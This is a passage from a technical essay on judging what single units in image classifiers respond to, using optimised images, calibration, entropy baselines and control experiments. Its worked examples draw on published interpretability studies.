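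These experiments show that a network can classify images well with little selectivity in single units. However, a network trained with the penalty may have learned a different solution from an ordinary network, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has.

### Changing one unit and measuring the class probabilities

A unit's effect has to be measured in the network that contains it. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, did this for all 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear model to convert the layer's activations into latent codes for an image generator. Then they changed one unit's activation, generated an image from the altered activations, and ran the classifier on that image.

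They repeated this for 100 images from each of several dog breeds and called a unit class-relevant if the probability of the breed changed by more than 0.15 on average. Most class-relevant units were relevant to only one breed, though a few were relevant to several. No unit reached the cut-off for border collies. Changing the unit shared by most of the breeds altered features such as colour and snout length, and could make the classifier predict a different breed.

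The cut-off favours images about which the classifier is uncertain. Lowering the correct class's logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.60 to 0.36, but one of 0.99 only to 0.97. A breed could therefore appear robust because the classifier starts out very confident, even if the breed's logits change as much as those of other breeds.

The measured change also reflects more than the unit's direct effect, because the classifier receives a new image in which the generator may have altered many features together, and those features affect other units. The direct effect is easy to calculate for a unit in the last hidden layer. Changing its activation by d changes each class's logit by d times the weight from the unit to that class, and the softmax then gives the new probabilities.

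Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, intervenes on those weights. He first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a list of features of which only a few are strongly active for any image. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units. To suppress a feature, he reduces the weights from the units that take part in it:

new weight = old weight · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

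Here c_j is the feature's contribution to unit j, and α sets the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus enhances the feature.

Flovik tested this on a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish ten classes. Suppressing the feature most associated with churches reduced accuracy for churches to nearly zero but hardly affected the other classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature, which was often active for both churches and petrol pumps, reduced accuracy for petrol pumps but left accuracy for churches largely unchanged. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass.

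He measures how much a class depends on a feature by the smallest α that brings the class's logit, leaving out its constant term, to zero. For weak edits, this is approximately

α_crit = z / Σ |c_j| w_j x_j

where z is the logit, x_j is the activation of unit j and w_j is its weight for the class. If z is 6 and the sum is 4, α_crit is 1.5. A smaller value means that a weaker edit is enough, so the class depends more on the feature.

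The method supports claims about features more than about single units. It scales the whole output of each unit involved, so it also weakens any other feature that uses the same units. The small effects on other classes suggest that this overlap mattered little for churches.

### A unit with a clear class and almost no effect

The class of an MEI describes an input that strongly activates the unit, while perturbing the unit measures its effect on the output. The two can differ. For example, images of churches activated the tower feature, but classifying them as churches did not depend on it.

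Unit E is in the last hidden layer of a ten-class network. It passes the composite criterion for "horse", with a confidence of 0.98 for each of its MEIs. Its weight is 2.1 to the horse logit and 2.0 to each of the other nine.

Suppose a photograph of a horse gives the unit an activation of 0.80 and the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.90. Setting the unit to zero lowers the horse logit by 1.68 and every other logit by 1.60. Only the difference of 0.08 affects the softmax, so the probability of "horse" falls from 0.900 to 0.893. If the unit had equal weights to all ten classes, the probability would not change. The network's confidence on the MEI is 0.98 because many other units also respond to the horse in the image, and they determine the result.

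Wehrheim and colleagues' procedure might still identify unit E as class-relevant. If their linear model had learned to associate the unit's activity with horses, lowering its activation could make the generated animal look less like a horse. The classifier would then give "horse" a lower probability, even though the unit has almost no direct influence on the decision.

### The case for measuring preference anyway

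A unit's preference can be interesting even if removing the unit has a small effect. Leavitt and Morcos warn that several units may do the same job, so that removing one changes little. Suppose ten units each raise the horse logit by 0.5 relative to the others, and the probability of "horse" is 0.90. Removing one unit lowers the probability to 0.85, a change of 0.05, which is below the cut-off of 0.15. Removing all ten lowers it to 0.06.

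Single-unit tests would miss this group, but a measure of preference could find it, because all ten units would have horses as their MEIs. An experimenter could then remove the ten together and compare the effect with that of removing ten other units from the same layer. Flovik already works in this order. He uses the features' average activations for each class to choose which ones to edit, then edits them to find out which matter.

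Measuring preference is also useful for questions that do not concern the output. Someone studying how a layer's responses change during training may want to know when units begin to prefer animals to textures, whether or not later layers use the difference. Bardon and colleagues say that face neurons' preference for visual features might still serve to detect faces, and that testing this would require perturbing the neurons.

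## What class probabilities mean on an optimised image

The network containing unit E labels the unit's MEIs "horse" with a probability of 0.98, although the unit contributes almost nothing to that probability. A high class probability on an MEI may come from the unit's preference for the class, from other units that the same image excites, from an image generator that tends to draw recognisable examples of its training classes, or from a classifier that gives high probabilities to almost any image. Only the unit's preference is evidence of specialisation, and the probability alone is not enough to identify the cause.

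### Other units excited by the same image

The search for an MEI uses only one unit's activation. Nguyen and colleagues note that the image for "hartebeest" also excites "impala", and conclude more generally that the target unit may not be the most active one in its layer. The image may then fail to show what is distinctive about the target.

The readout classifier processes the whole image, including parts that do not affect the target unit. If the unit really prefers horses, the search ends at a horse and the classifier recognises it. But the class probability is misleading if the unit responds to only one feature of the image. Suppose a unit responds only to large brown areas, and 60% of the generator's brownest images are horses, 30% are deer and 10% are dogs. Each search ends at one of these animals, and the classifier gives that animal's class a probability of 0.98. If three searches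 are independent, they all end at the same animal with probability 0.60³ + 0.30³ + 0.10³ = 0.24. About a quarter of such units would then pass the composite criterion if their activations were high enough, most of them as "horse" units. The three PROTES variants are not independent, so they might agree even more often.

One remedy is to search for images that excite the target more than its neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying the softmax function to the activations of a whole layer and maximising the target's value. In a layer of two units, for example, image P might give the target an activation of 8 and its neighbour 9, while image Q gives them 7 and 3. Maximising the target's activation would favour P, because 8 is more than 7. Maximising its softmax would favour Q, because the softmax is 0.27 on P and 0.98 on Q. The activations of spiking units lie between 0 and 1, so they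 would need to be scaled up first. Otherwise, the target's softmax in a layer of 64 such units could never exceed about 0.04.

According to *Feature Visualization*, the easiest way to raise a class's softmax probability is often to make the other classes unlikely rather than to add evidence for the class. A selective search in a hidden layer could similarly find an image that suppresses the neighbouring neurons but excites the target only moderately. *Feature Visualization* reports that strong regularisation with a generative model fixes the problem for output classes. However, this regularisation makes the result depend more on the generator.

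### A generator trained on the classifier's own classes

Both generators that Pospelov and colleagues tried were trained on CIFAR-10, which has the same ten classes as the readout classifier. An SN-GAN learns to imitate its training images, so most of its latent codes should produce pictures that resemble one of the ten classes, even if the codes were not chosen to excite a unit. This is an inference from the training method, and the size of the effect is unknown because Pospelov and colleagues do not report class probabilities for random generator images.

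Many random images from the generator could meet the confidence condition even though they weren't optimised for any unit. If 60% of them have a confidence of at least 0.75, then finding that 90% of a layer's MEIs do is less impressive than it looks alone.

A study of living neurons shows how much the choice of baseline can change the interpretation. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) evolved images for sites in the visual cortex of two monkeys. They measured each image's complexity as the share of its frequency components needed to reconstruct it. The searches began with irregular grey textures, with a median complexity of 0.033, and ended with images at about 0.16. Compared with the starting textures, this increase might suggest that the neurons prefer complex images.

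Rose and colleagues then made two kinds of comparison image without using any neuron. They shuffled the numbers in the final latent codes, and they ran imitation searches that scored each image by how close its code was to a random target code.

| Images | Median complexity, monkey A | Median complexity, monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved for neurons | 0.161 | 0.162 |
| Shuffled codes | 0.224 | 0.226 |
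| Imitation searches | 0.196 | 0.204 |

The generator's images were more complex when no neuron guided the search, so the neurons had kept complexity below the generator's default level. The rise from 0.033 had suggested nearly the opposite. Researchers could misread the entropy of class probabilities in the same way if they compare MEIs only with a uniform distribution and not with the generator's usual images.

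Rose and colleagues' generator was also less tied to a list of classes. It learned to reconstruct images from the activations of a CaffeNet layer, and they note that untrained points in its latent space can produce pictures that resemble no particular object. This makes it easier to detect when a unit does not prefer an object.

### Calibration on photographs

On labelled photographs, a class probability has a meaning that one can test. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which

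P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.80, about 80 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident if fewer are.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose there are two bins. One has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other has 40 with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

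Guo and colleagues compared two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The average confidence of LeNet, an older five-layer network, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In further experiments, calibration worsened as networks became deeper or wider. Batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, worsened the calibration of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the overconfidence.

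Their explanation is that a network can keep reducing its training loss by raising its confidence, even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 on an image reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the prediction. In one of their networks, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, which means the network became more accurate as its probabilities became less realistic.

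Although these networks are now old, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) still describes modern deep classifiers as generally accurate but often overconfident. The spiking ResNet18 belongs to the same family as the overconfident ResNet and was trained for 1,000 epochs, so overconfidence would not be surprising. Pospelov and colleagues report its accuracy, 86%, but not its average confidence, which is also needed to tell whether it is overconfident.

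Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, a confidence of 0.75 on an MEI does not necessarily mean a 75% chance of being right. Calibration compares predictions with correct labels, and an MEI has no label. A person could label an MEI that plainly shows a frog, but for a brown four-legged shape with no clear head or tail, there may be no correct choice between horse and deer.

### Rescaling the logits

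Overconfidence can come entirely from the scale of the logits. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an MEI a horse logit of 2 and a logit of 0 for each of the other nine classes. The probability of "horse" is

exp(2) / [exp(2) + 9] = 7.39 / 16.39 = 0.45

If every logit doubles, the horse logit becomes 4 and the others stay at 0. The probability rises to 54.60 / 63.60 = 0.86.

| Multiplier | Horse logit | Confidence | Normalised entropy |
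|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 1.65 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The unit, its image and the ranking of the ten classes are the same in every row. But the image fails a cut-off of 0.75 with the original logits and passes it when they are doubled, though multiplying them by about 1.65 would be enough.

The multiplier is the inverse of the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature always increases the entropy, apart from trivial cases such as equal logits. The probabilities approach a uniform distribution as the temperature grows, and all the probability goes to the top class as it falls towards zero. One can change the temperature without the logits by raising each probability to the power of the multiplier and dividing each result by their sum. Squaring the probabilities in the example gives 0.203 for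 horse and a total of 0.034 for the other nine classes, so the new probability of horse is 0.203 / 0.237, which is again 0.86.

Lowering the cut-off cannot fully compensate for a different temperature, because the temperature also affects how images rank by confidence. With the original logits, an MEI with a probability of 0.50 for both cat and dog has higher confidence than the horse image in the example, which has 0.45. Doubling the logits raises the horse image to 0.86 but leaves the cat–dog image at 0.50, because its top two logits are equal. This reverses the ranking of the two units, although each image still has the same top class or tie.

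In a spiking network, the scale of the logits may also depend on how long the network receives the image. If the output layer adds up its input over time, 50 time steps give logits about 2.5 times as large as 20 steps. A horse logit of 2 would become 5, and the confidence would rise from 0.45 to 0.94. An output layer that averages over time would avoid this.

### Images unlike the training data

A classifier's confidence can be badly misleading on unusual images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in 2015 that classifiers confidently assign classes to patterns that people cannot recognise. Their later survey calls these "rubbish" or "fooling" examples, and the noisy "bell pepper" image is one. Its class probabilities have low entropy even though people cannot see a pepper in it.

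Hein and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for networks that use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and its logits are a linear function of the input within each region. If one multiplies an image's pixel values by an ever larger number t, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

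z_k = t · u_k + v_k

where u_k and v_k are constants. If one class has the largest u_k, its lead over the others grows in proportion to t. A lead that grows by 0.05 for each unit of t reaches about 5 at t = 100 and about 10 at t = 200, so the confidence approaches 1 however meaningless the image is.

This proof does not apply directly to the MEIs in the spiking study, because a generator produces pixel values in a limited range and a spiking unit can fire at most once per time step, so the logits probably have a limit too. The proof is still a useful warning that high confidence does not require resemblance to the training images. The fooling images are more relevant because they stay within the normal range of pixel values. An image generator removes most of their noise, but it does not ensure that the classifier's confidence on the generated images is appropriate.

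More recently, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined calibration when the test images differ from the training images in realistic ways. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from other hospital scanners, places and populations or, for models trained on photographs, on other types of picture. They also compared methods for correcting the probabilities after training.

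Correction worked better on shifted images when the data used to fit it included some pictures unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. The textures helped even for medical scans, which look nothing like them. When calibration improved on shifted images, it often got worse on ordinary ones. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, with or without correction.

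The results suggest that a readout classifier for MEIs should start from a pretrained network and that its calibration data should include some unrelated images. This is an extrapolation, because every shifted image in the study still had a correct label from the task's list of classes, and none was optimised to excite a unit. If ordinary changes of scanner or location can worsen calibration, there is little reason to assume that a classifier stays calibrated on images produced by activation maximisation.

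### Entropy during training

The readout classifier changed along with the units between epoch 5 and epoch 700. Early in training, a classifier has learned little about any class, so its logits are usually similar and its probabilities are close to uniform for most images.

A unit could prefer the same picture of a horse throughout training while the classifier becomes more confident about that picture. Suppose the
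horse logit is 0.5 at epoch 5 and 5 at epoch 700, with the other nine logits at 0 both times. The confidence then rises from 0.15 to 0.94 and the normalised entropy falls from 0.99 to 0.15. A plot of entropy against epoch would make the unit look increasingly specialised, although its preference never changed.

Comparing only epochs with similar accuracy would not remove the problem. Guo and colleagues found that a network's probabilities can keep moving towards 0 and 1 long after its accuracy has nearly stopped improving. The number of units above a confidence cut-off could therefore keep growing late in training even if the units themselves had not changed.

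The bias causes selective units to be undercounted early in training, when the classifier is unsure. The finding that some appear in the early epochs is therefore not an artefact of that uncertainty, and units may even have specialised earlier than the counts indicate. The claim that units become more specialised as training continues is less secure, because the classifier's growing confidence would produce the same trend.

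Comparing layers at a single epoch avoids this confound, but units in the last spiking layer are close to the output. If such a unit has a larger weight to "horse" than to the other classes, an image that maximises the unit's activation also raises the horse logit relative to the others. An early unit affects the logits only through many later layers. Part of the difference in entropy between early and late layers may therefore reflect distance from the output, in addition to how specialised the units are. The published results don't measure how large that part is.

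Overconfidence may also explain the second low-entropy peak, in the first spiking layer, where units respond to colours and textures. An overconfident classifier could label a mostly blue picture "ship" or "airplane", since blue backgrounds are common in both classes. If this is right, random generator images of the same colours should have equally low entropy.

### Control experiments

Each of the following controls would remove at least one of these alternative explanations.

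| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | In the preprint by Pospelov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generator images, same epoch | Low entropy that the generator and classifier produce without any unit | Whether the unit needs the whole object or one part | Not reported |
| Photographs, same epoch | A fall in entropy that affects all images equally | The generator's preference for certain classes | Not reported |
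| A fixed, independent classifier | A change in the readout that looks like a change in the unit | The fixed classifier's own errors on MEIs | Not reported |
| A generator trained on different images | A class that comes from the first generator's training data | Overconfidence of the classifier | A second generator, trained on the same ten classes |
| Temperature scaling | Average overconfidence on photographs | Overconfidence specific to MEIs | Not reported |

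Random generator images would be the most informative addition. They should be as similar as possible to images found by a search, because a search may end in unusual parts of the latent space. Shuffling the numbers in each MEI's code, as Rose and colleagues did, changes only their order. One could then rank each MEI's confidence as a percentile among those of the shuffled images. If 700 of 1,000 shuffled codes produce images with a confidence above 0.90, an MEI with a confidence of 0.90 is unremarkable.

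Test photographs provide a reference for changes in the entropy of MEIs during training. Suppose the mean normalised entropy falls between two epochs from 0.90 to 0.10 for photographs and from 0.95 to 0.15 for MEIs. Both fall by 0.80, so the fall for MEIs is no evidence that the units have changed, since the classifier may have become more confident about images in general. That explanation would be less likely if the entropy fell much further for MEIs than for photographs. The comparison is less reliable when either set of images starts or ends near 0 or 1, because normalised entropy cannot go beyond those limits.

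A fixed classifier addresses the training problem more directly, because any fall in entropy would have to come from the images. It would also help with the bird-ship unit. Ideally, it would have a different design from the network under study and be trained on different images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that groups of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, so averaging several classifiers might be better than using one. They also found that such groups did better when each model was corrected separately, without the texture images.

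Rose and colleagues used an independent network, AlexNet, to interpret their evolved images, and their results show that its responses also need a baseline. They selected sets of AlexNet units that preferred particular kinds of picture and measured each set's response to images evolved for three stages of the monkeys' visual cortex. The set for black-and-white gratings responded far more to images from the earliest stage, and this result is convincing. They also report that the set for faces responded more to images from the inferotemporal cortex, but that result is hard to distinguish from chance. For the face units, the differences between stages had p-values of 0.052 and 0.066 in the two monkeys, compared with 0.090 and 0.083 for 200 AlexNet units chosen at random. In monkey A, the random units had an average response of 0.08 to the inferotemporal images, about the same as the face units'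 0.07.

A classifier that is independent of the unit is also not necessarily independent of the generator. The generator in that experiment learned to invert CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, so the generator and the classifier may be biased towards the same features.

The two generators in the spiking study have a similar connection, because they share a training set. If both lead to the same classes, the agreement rules out the SN-GAN's design as the cause, but not a bias towards the ten classes. Readers also cannot check how closely the classes agree, because Pospelov and colleagues do not show separate class probabilities for the VQ-VAE images. A stricter test would use a generator trained on textures, or on objects outside CIFAR-10. If optimising images for a supposed horse unit still produced horse-like shapes, the generator's training data would be unlikely to explain them.

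Temperature scaling is the correction that takes the least work. It uses labelled photographs that the classifier did not see in training, and chooses the temperature that minimises the average of −ln p for the correct classes. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem has a single solution if the classifier makes at least one mistake on those photographs. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero and the classifier becomes completely certain of everything. With an accuracy of 86%, the spiking network would make about 1,400 mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, so this case would not arise. The method also works on spiking networks; *Unleashing the Potential of Spiking Neural Networks by Dynamic Confidence* (2023) applies it to make their softmax confidence more reliable.

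Fitting a new temperature at each epoch would not solve the training problem, however. A calibrated classifier's average confidence should match its accuracy, so it should be about 0.40 when the classifier is right 40% of the time and about 0.86 when it is right 86% of the time. Calibration therefore preserves the uncertainty early in training, which is justified. Only a classifier that stays the same across epochs can separate the units' development from the network's growing accuracy.

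Testing whether a unit prefers a whole horse or only its colour requires a selective search or images that separate the two. Changing the temperature or the classifier does not test this. Most of the other controls would need no new searches. Pospelov and colleagues have published their software and offer the full sets of MEIs on request, so another group could pass the existing images through a fixed classifier and measure how much of the fall in entropy remains.

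## Whether an optimised image represents what the unit responds to

Even if the controls work and a fixed, independent classifier confirms that a unit's MEI shows a ship, calling the unit a ship unit assumes that it also prefers ships among ordinary images. The MEI is a single image at the top of the unit's range, and most ordinary photographs excite the unit far less. The unit may prefer a different class at those lower levels of activation.

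### What the strongest stimulus can guarantee

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) worked out how much a unit's extreme responses reveal about its other responses. They treat the unit as a function f that maps an image to an activation between 0 and 1. An observer knows the images with the lowest and highest activations, and both activation values, which is more than an MEI alone provides. The observer must predict f(x) for a new image x.

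One simple rule is to guess the midpoint every time. The error can then never exceed half the unit's range:

|f(x) − guess| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if the observer knows only that f is a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is another function with the same two extremes on which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

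The proof uses pairs of functions like the following. Let x be a single number, and let both functions have a minimum activation of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1 at x = 0.8. The second climbs from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the functions give 0 and 1, so any guess at the activation there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both consist of straight segments, and a large enough neural network can reproduce such functions exactly.

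A second theorem shows that the observer cannot be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Stronger assumptions about f help little. If f is convex, the unavoidable error falls only from half of the range to a quarter. A known limit on how fast the activation can change with the input helps only if the limit is small. The extremes determine the whole function if it is constant, or if it is a straight line with a single input.

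These worst-case results show that any given rule fails for some function. They do not show that trained networks contain such functions or that predictions usually fail on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out progress with optimised images. An MEI could still be good evidence about a unit, but researchers have to measure how good.

### Networks altered to produce any picture

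Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which optimised images have nothing to do with a unit's ordinary behaviour. Their first method adds a small circuit. Let F be the activation of the original unit and D the activation of a decoy unit whose optimised image the attacker wants people to see. A classifier sets z to 1 for photographs and to 0 for the images that occur during optimisation. The altered unit A is then

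B = max(0, D − k·z)

C = max(0, F + k·z − k)

A = B + C

where k is at least as large as D and F. Suppose D = 8, F = 3 and k = 10. For a photograph, B = 0 and C = 3, so A copies the original unit. During optimisation, B = 8 and C = 0, so A copies the decoy.

The classifier distinguished photographs from optimisation images with 99.49% accuracy. The group used this circuit to make a unit's optimised image show the Mona Lisa. In another demonstration, they swapped the optimised images among the output units of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

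The second method needs no classifier. It adds a term to each unit that is zero for every activation that photographs produce and positive only for higher activations. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy.

Pospelov and colleagues trained their own network, so deliberate tampering is not a concern there, though it would be for someone auditing a network that another party supplied. For other uses, the demonstrations matter because they show that a unit's behaviour on photographs does not constrain what it does at higher activations. Whether ordinary training also makes units behave differently at those activations is an empirical question.

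### How ordinary networks process optimised images

To investigate this, Geirhos and colleagues studied the output units of an unaltered Inception-V1, whose classes are known. They compared the activations that a class's optimised images and its photographs produced in each earlier layer, using rank correlation. They then rescaled the result:

score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_opt is the correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of one class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10. A score of 1 would mean that the layer processes optimised images the same way it processes photographs of the class.

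The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of crocodiles resembled optimised images of crocodiles no more than they resembled photographs of flowers or pizza.

Part of the gap may come from style. Photographs share natural lighting and texture, which these optimised images lacked because they were made without an image generator. A low score in early layers could reflect unnatural texture even if later layers recognise the crocodiles in both kinds of image by the same parts. Repeating the comparison with the SN-GAN's images would show how much a generator narrows the gap.

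Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which are not activated by any image in the ImageNet training set. Counting each position in a channel as a separate unit, they found that 2.3% to 4.4% of the units in three ResNets were silent. At most 0.7% of whole channels were silent. The optimised images for silent channels looked no different from those for other channels. If a silent channel responded strongly and consistently to its MEIs, it could pass the composite criterion for "ship" even though no training photograph of a ship had activated it.

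Silent channels are an extreme case of a common difference between activations for optimised images and for photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimised images almost always activated a channel about ten times as strongly as the photographs that excited it most. The ratio was only 1.79 for the CaffeNet output unit that Xiao and Kreiman tested with an image generator, so the tenfold difference is not universal. If it held for a spiking unit that reached 0.80 of its maximum for its MEI, the unit would reach only about 0.08 for the photographs that excited it most.

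Borowski and colleagues tried to remove the difference by stopping each search once the activation matched that of the strongest photographs. The resulting images had low contrast and hardly any meaningful features. Recognisable content appeared only after the activation had exceeded the range that photographs produced. A search with an image generator might do better, because the generator's pictures can resemble objects from the start.

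### Predicting responses to photographs

In their main experiment, Borowski and colleagues measured how well optimised images help people predict a unit's responses. Participants saw either optimised images or photographs as references for a channel of Inception-V1. They then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that strongly excited the channel. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reference images | Participants | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
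|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most and nine least exciting | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine most and nine least exciting, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One most exciting, second experiment | 23 | 64% | 73% |

Optimised images contain information about responses to photographs, which the theorems allow but do not guarantee, but photographs were more informative in every condition. Experts did no better than lay people, so inexperience with such pictures probably does not explain the difference. With a single optimised image, the condition closest to labelling a unit by one MEI, accuracy was only 14 points above chance.

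The photographs had an advantage because the exciting reference and test photographs came from the same extreme of the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test should use natural inputs because the purpose is to explain how units behave on them. The task was also easier because the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Accuracy would probably be lower for photographs that excite the channel to a similar degree.

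Geirhos and colleagues later asked whether some units are more predictable than others. They started optimisation from a photograph that excited a unit and measured the angle by which the optimisation path changed direction. Units whose paths were straighter at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability. Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary, but it raises the possibility that MEIs are a better guide to some units than to others.

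### Units with several preferred inputs

A unit that detects grocery stores has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call such a unit multifaceted. They made a separate optimised image for each kind of input.

1. Collect photographs that excite the unit. For an output unit, these were the roughly 1,300 training images of its class. For a hidden unit, they were the 1,000 most exciting of 50,000 photographs.
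2. Sort the photographs into ten clusters according to the activations they produce in one of the network's layers.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Start a separate gradient ascent from each average.

For CaffeNet's "grocery store" output unit, the optimised images included rows of produce, a cashier and a shopfront. CaffeNet classified two of the images as "custard apple" and "fig", and ranked "grocery store" second. The readout can therefore give the wrong class even for a unit whose class is known, because an image that excites the unit may also contain good evidence for another class.

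Units in the first two hidden layers had no noticeably different facets, but variety increased from the third layer on. One unit in a late layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it better than any class.

Starting from different photographs does not always reveal the facets. For one hidden unit, searches that began from images of a white photocopier and a truck both ended at something like a yellow dog. The photographs used to make those starting images were among the 2% that most excited the unit, yet the final pictures showed no trace of them. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand and selected their hidden-layer examples to show variety, so the study does not establish how many facets a typical unit has.

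The bird-ship unit suggests a simple numerical example. Suppose a spiking unit responds to the ten CIFAR-10 classes as follows.

| | Ship | Bird | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest response to any generator image | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Average response to photographs | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Suppose a unit responds to photographs of both ships and birds, with a slight preference for birds, but a search that finds its true maximum always ends at a ship. If the readout classifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.98 each time, the unit passes the composite criterion with perfect stability. The pooled entropy would also remain low, because none of the MEIs is a bird.

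A less reliable search might reveal more of what the unit responds to, because repeated runs can end at different peaks. Suppose each independent run ends at a ship with a probability of 0.70 and at a bird with a probability of 0.30. Three runs would all end at ships 34% of the time, all end at birds 3% of the time, and find both otherwise. Ten runs would miss the birds only 3% of the time. Improving the optimiser makes the MEI a better estimate of the maximum, but it can also make the runs miss the second peak more often.

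### Different concepts at different activation levels

A unit's preference can also change between moderate and high activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for such changes in the last layer of a ResNet18. They divided each channel's nonzero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts, such as "street" or "sky", that best matched the parts of the photographs where the channel's activation fell in that range.

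One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. For a unit like this, the strongest stimulus is a reasonable guide to what else it responds to, although it makes the preference look narrower than it is. Another unit responded to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. The lowest range was uninformative for 93% of the 128 sampled units, because its labels were mostly mixtures of colours and general concepts like those the method also assigns to untrained networks.

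La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full activation range. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. The increase does not show that moderate activations are more mixed than high ones, because checking more ranges gives more chances to find unrelated concepts. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of units would have at least one such range.

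La Rosa and colleagues also call the judgement subjective, and the labels fit loosely. The chosen concepts covered on average only 22% of the area where a unit's activation fell in even the highest range. But about 15% of the units responded to related concepts across all ranges, and for these it is much safer to infer what the unit responds to from its strongest stimulus.

### Searches that agree, and what they agree on

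Repeated searches often find similar MEIs. Erhan and colleagues saw this with random starts, and Pospelov and colleagues saw it with different search methods. This agreement supports MEIs because it makes it less likely that an MEI is an accident of where the search began.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides a case where the preferences are known independently. TRIBE v2 predicts brain-scan responses from the features of a video network. Bladon and Bent used gradient ascent, without an image generator, to find still images that raised the predicted activity of one brain region above the average elsewhere. They ran five searches from random starts for each of seven regions.

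The five images for each region shared features. Those for the earliest visual area contained small oriented edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organised in later areas. Images for a region that normally responds to motion contained streaks, even though the images were still. Those for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, contained eyes, noses and jaws. The method used no generator, so a generator's bias towards drawing faces cannot explain this result. The optimised face also raised the region's predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did, so an unnaturally strong stimulus can still belong to the right category.

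The region that responds to places is a counterexample to any rule that accepts images because the searches agree. Its five images were the most consistent of all, but they showed parallel lines rather than recognisable scenes or buildings. Even perfect agreement would not have helped a classifier find the right category.

The study has other limitations. Bladon and Bent judged the similarity by eye and replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had produced. In the model, the image optimised for the third visual area excited the fourth area more. The targets were averages over whole regions, which may have simpler preferences than single units. The study also tested the model's predictions rather than living brains.

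Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, took a different approach and mapped images that a unit treats as nearly equivalent to its MEI. Their method searches for an image x that does two things at once:

- make ‖h(x) − h(MEI)‖ as large as possible
- make |a(x) − a(MEI)| as small as possible

Here h is the image's representation at a chosen stage of the network, such as its pixels or the activations of a layer, and a is the unit's activation. The two aims conflict, so the search keeps images that cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on the other.

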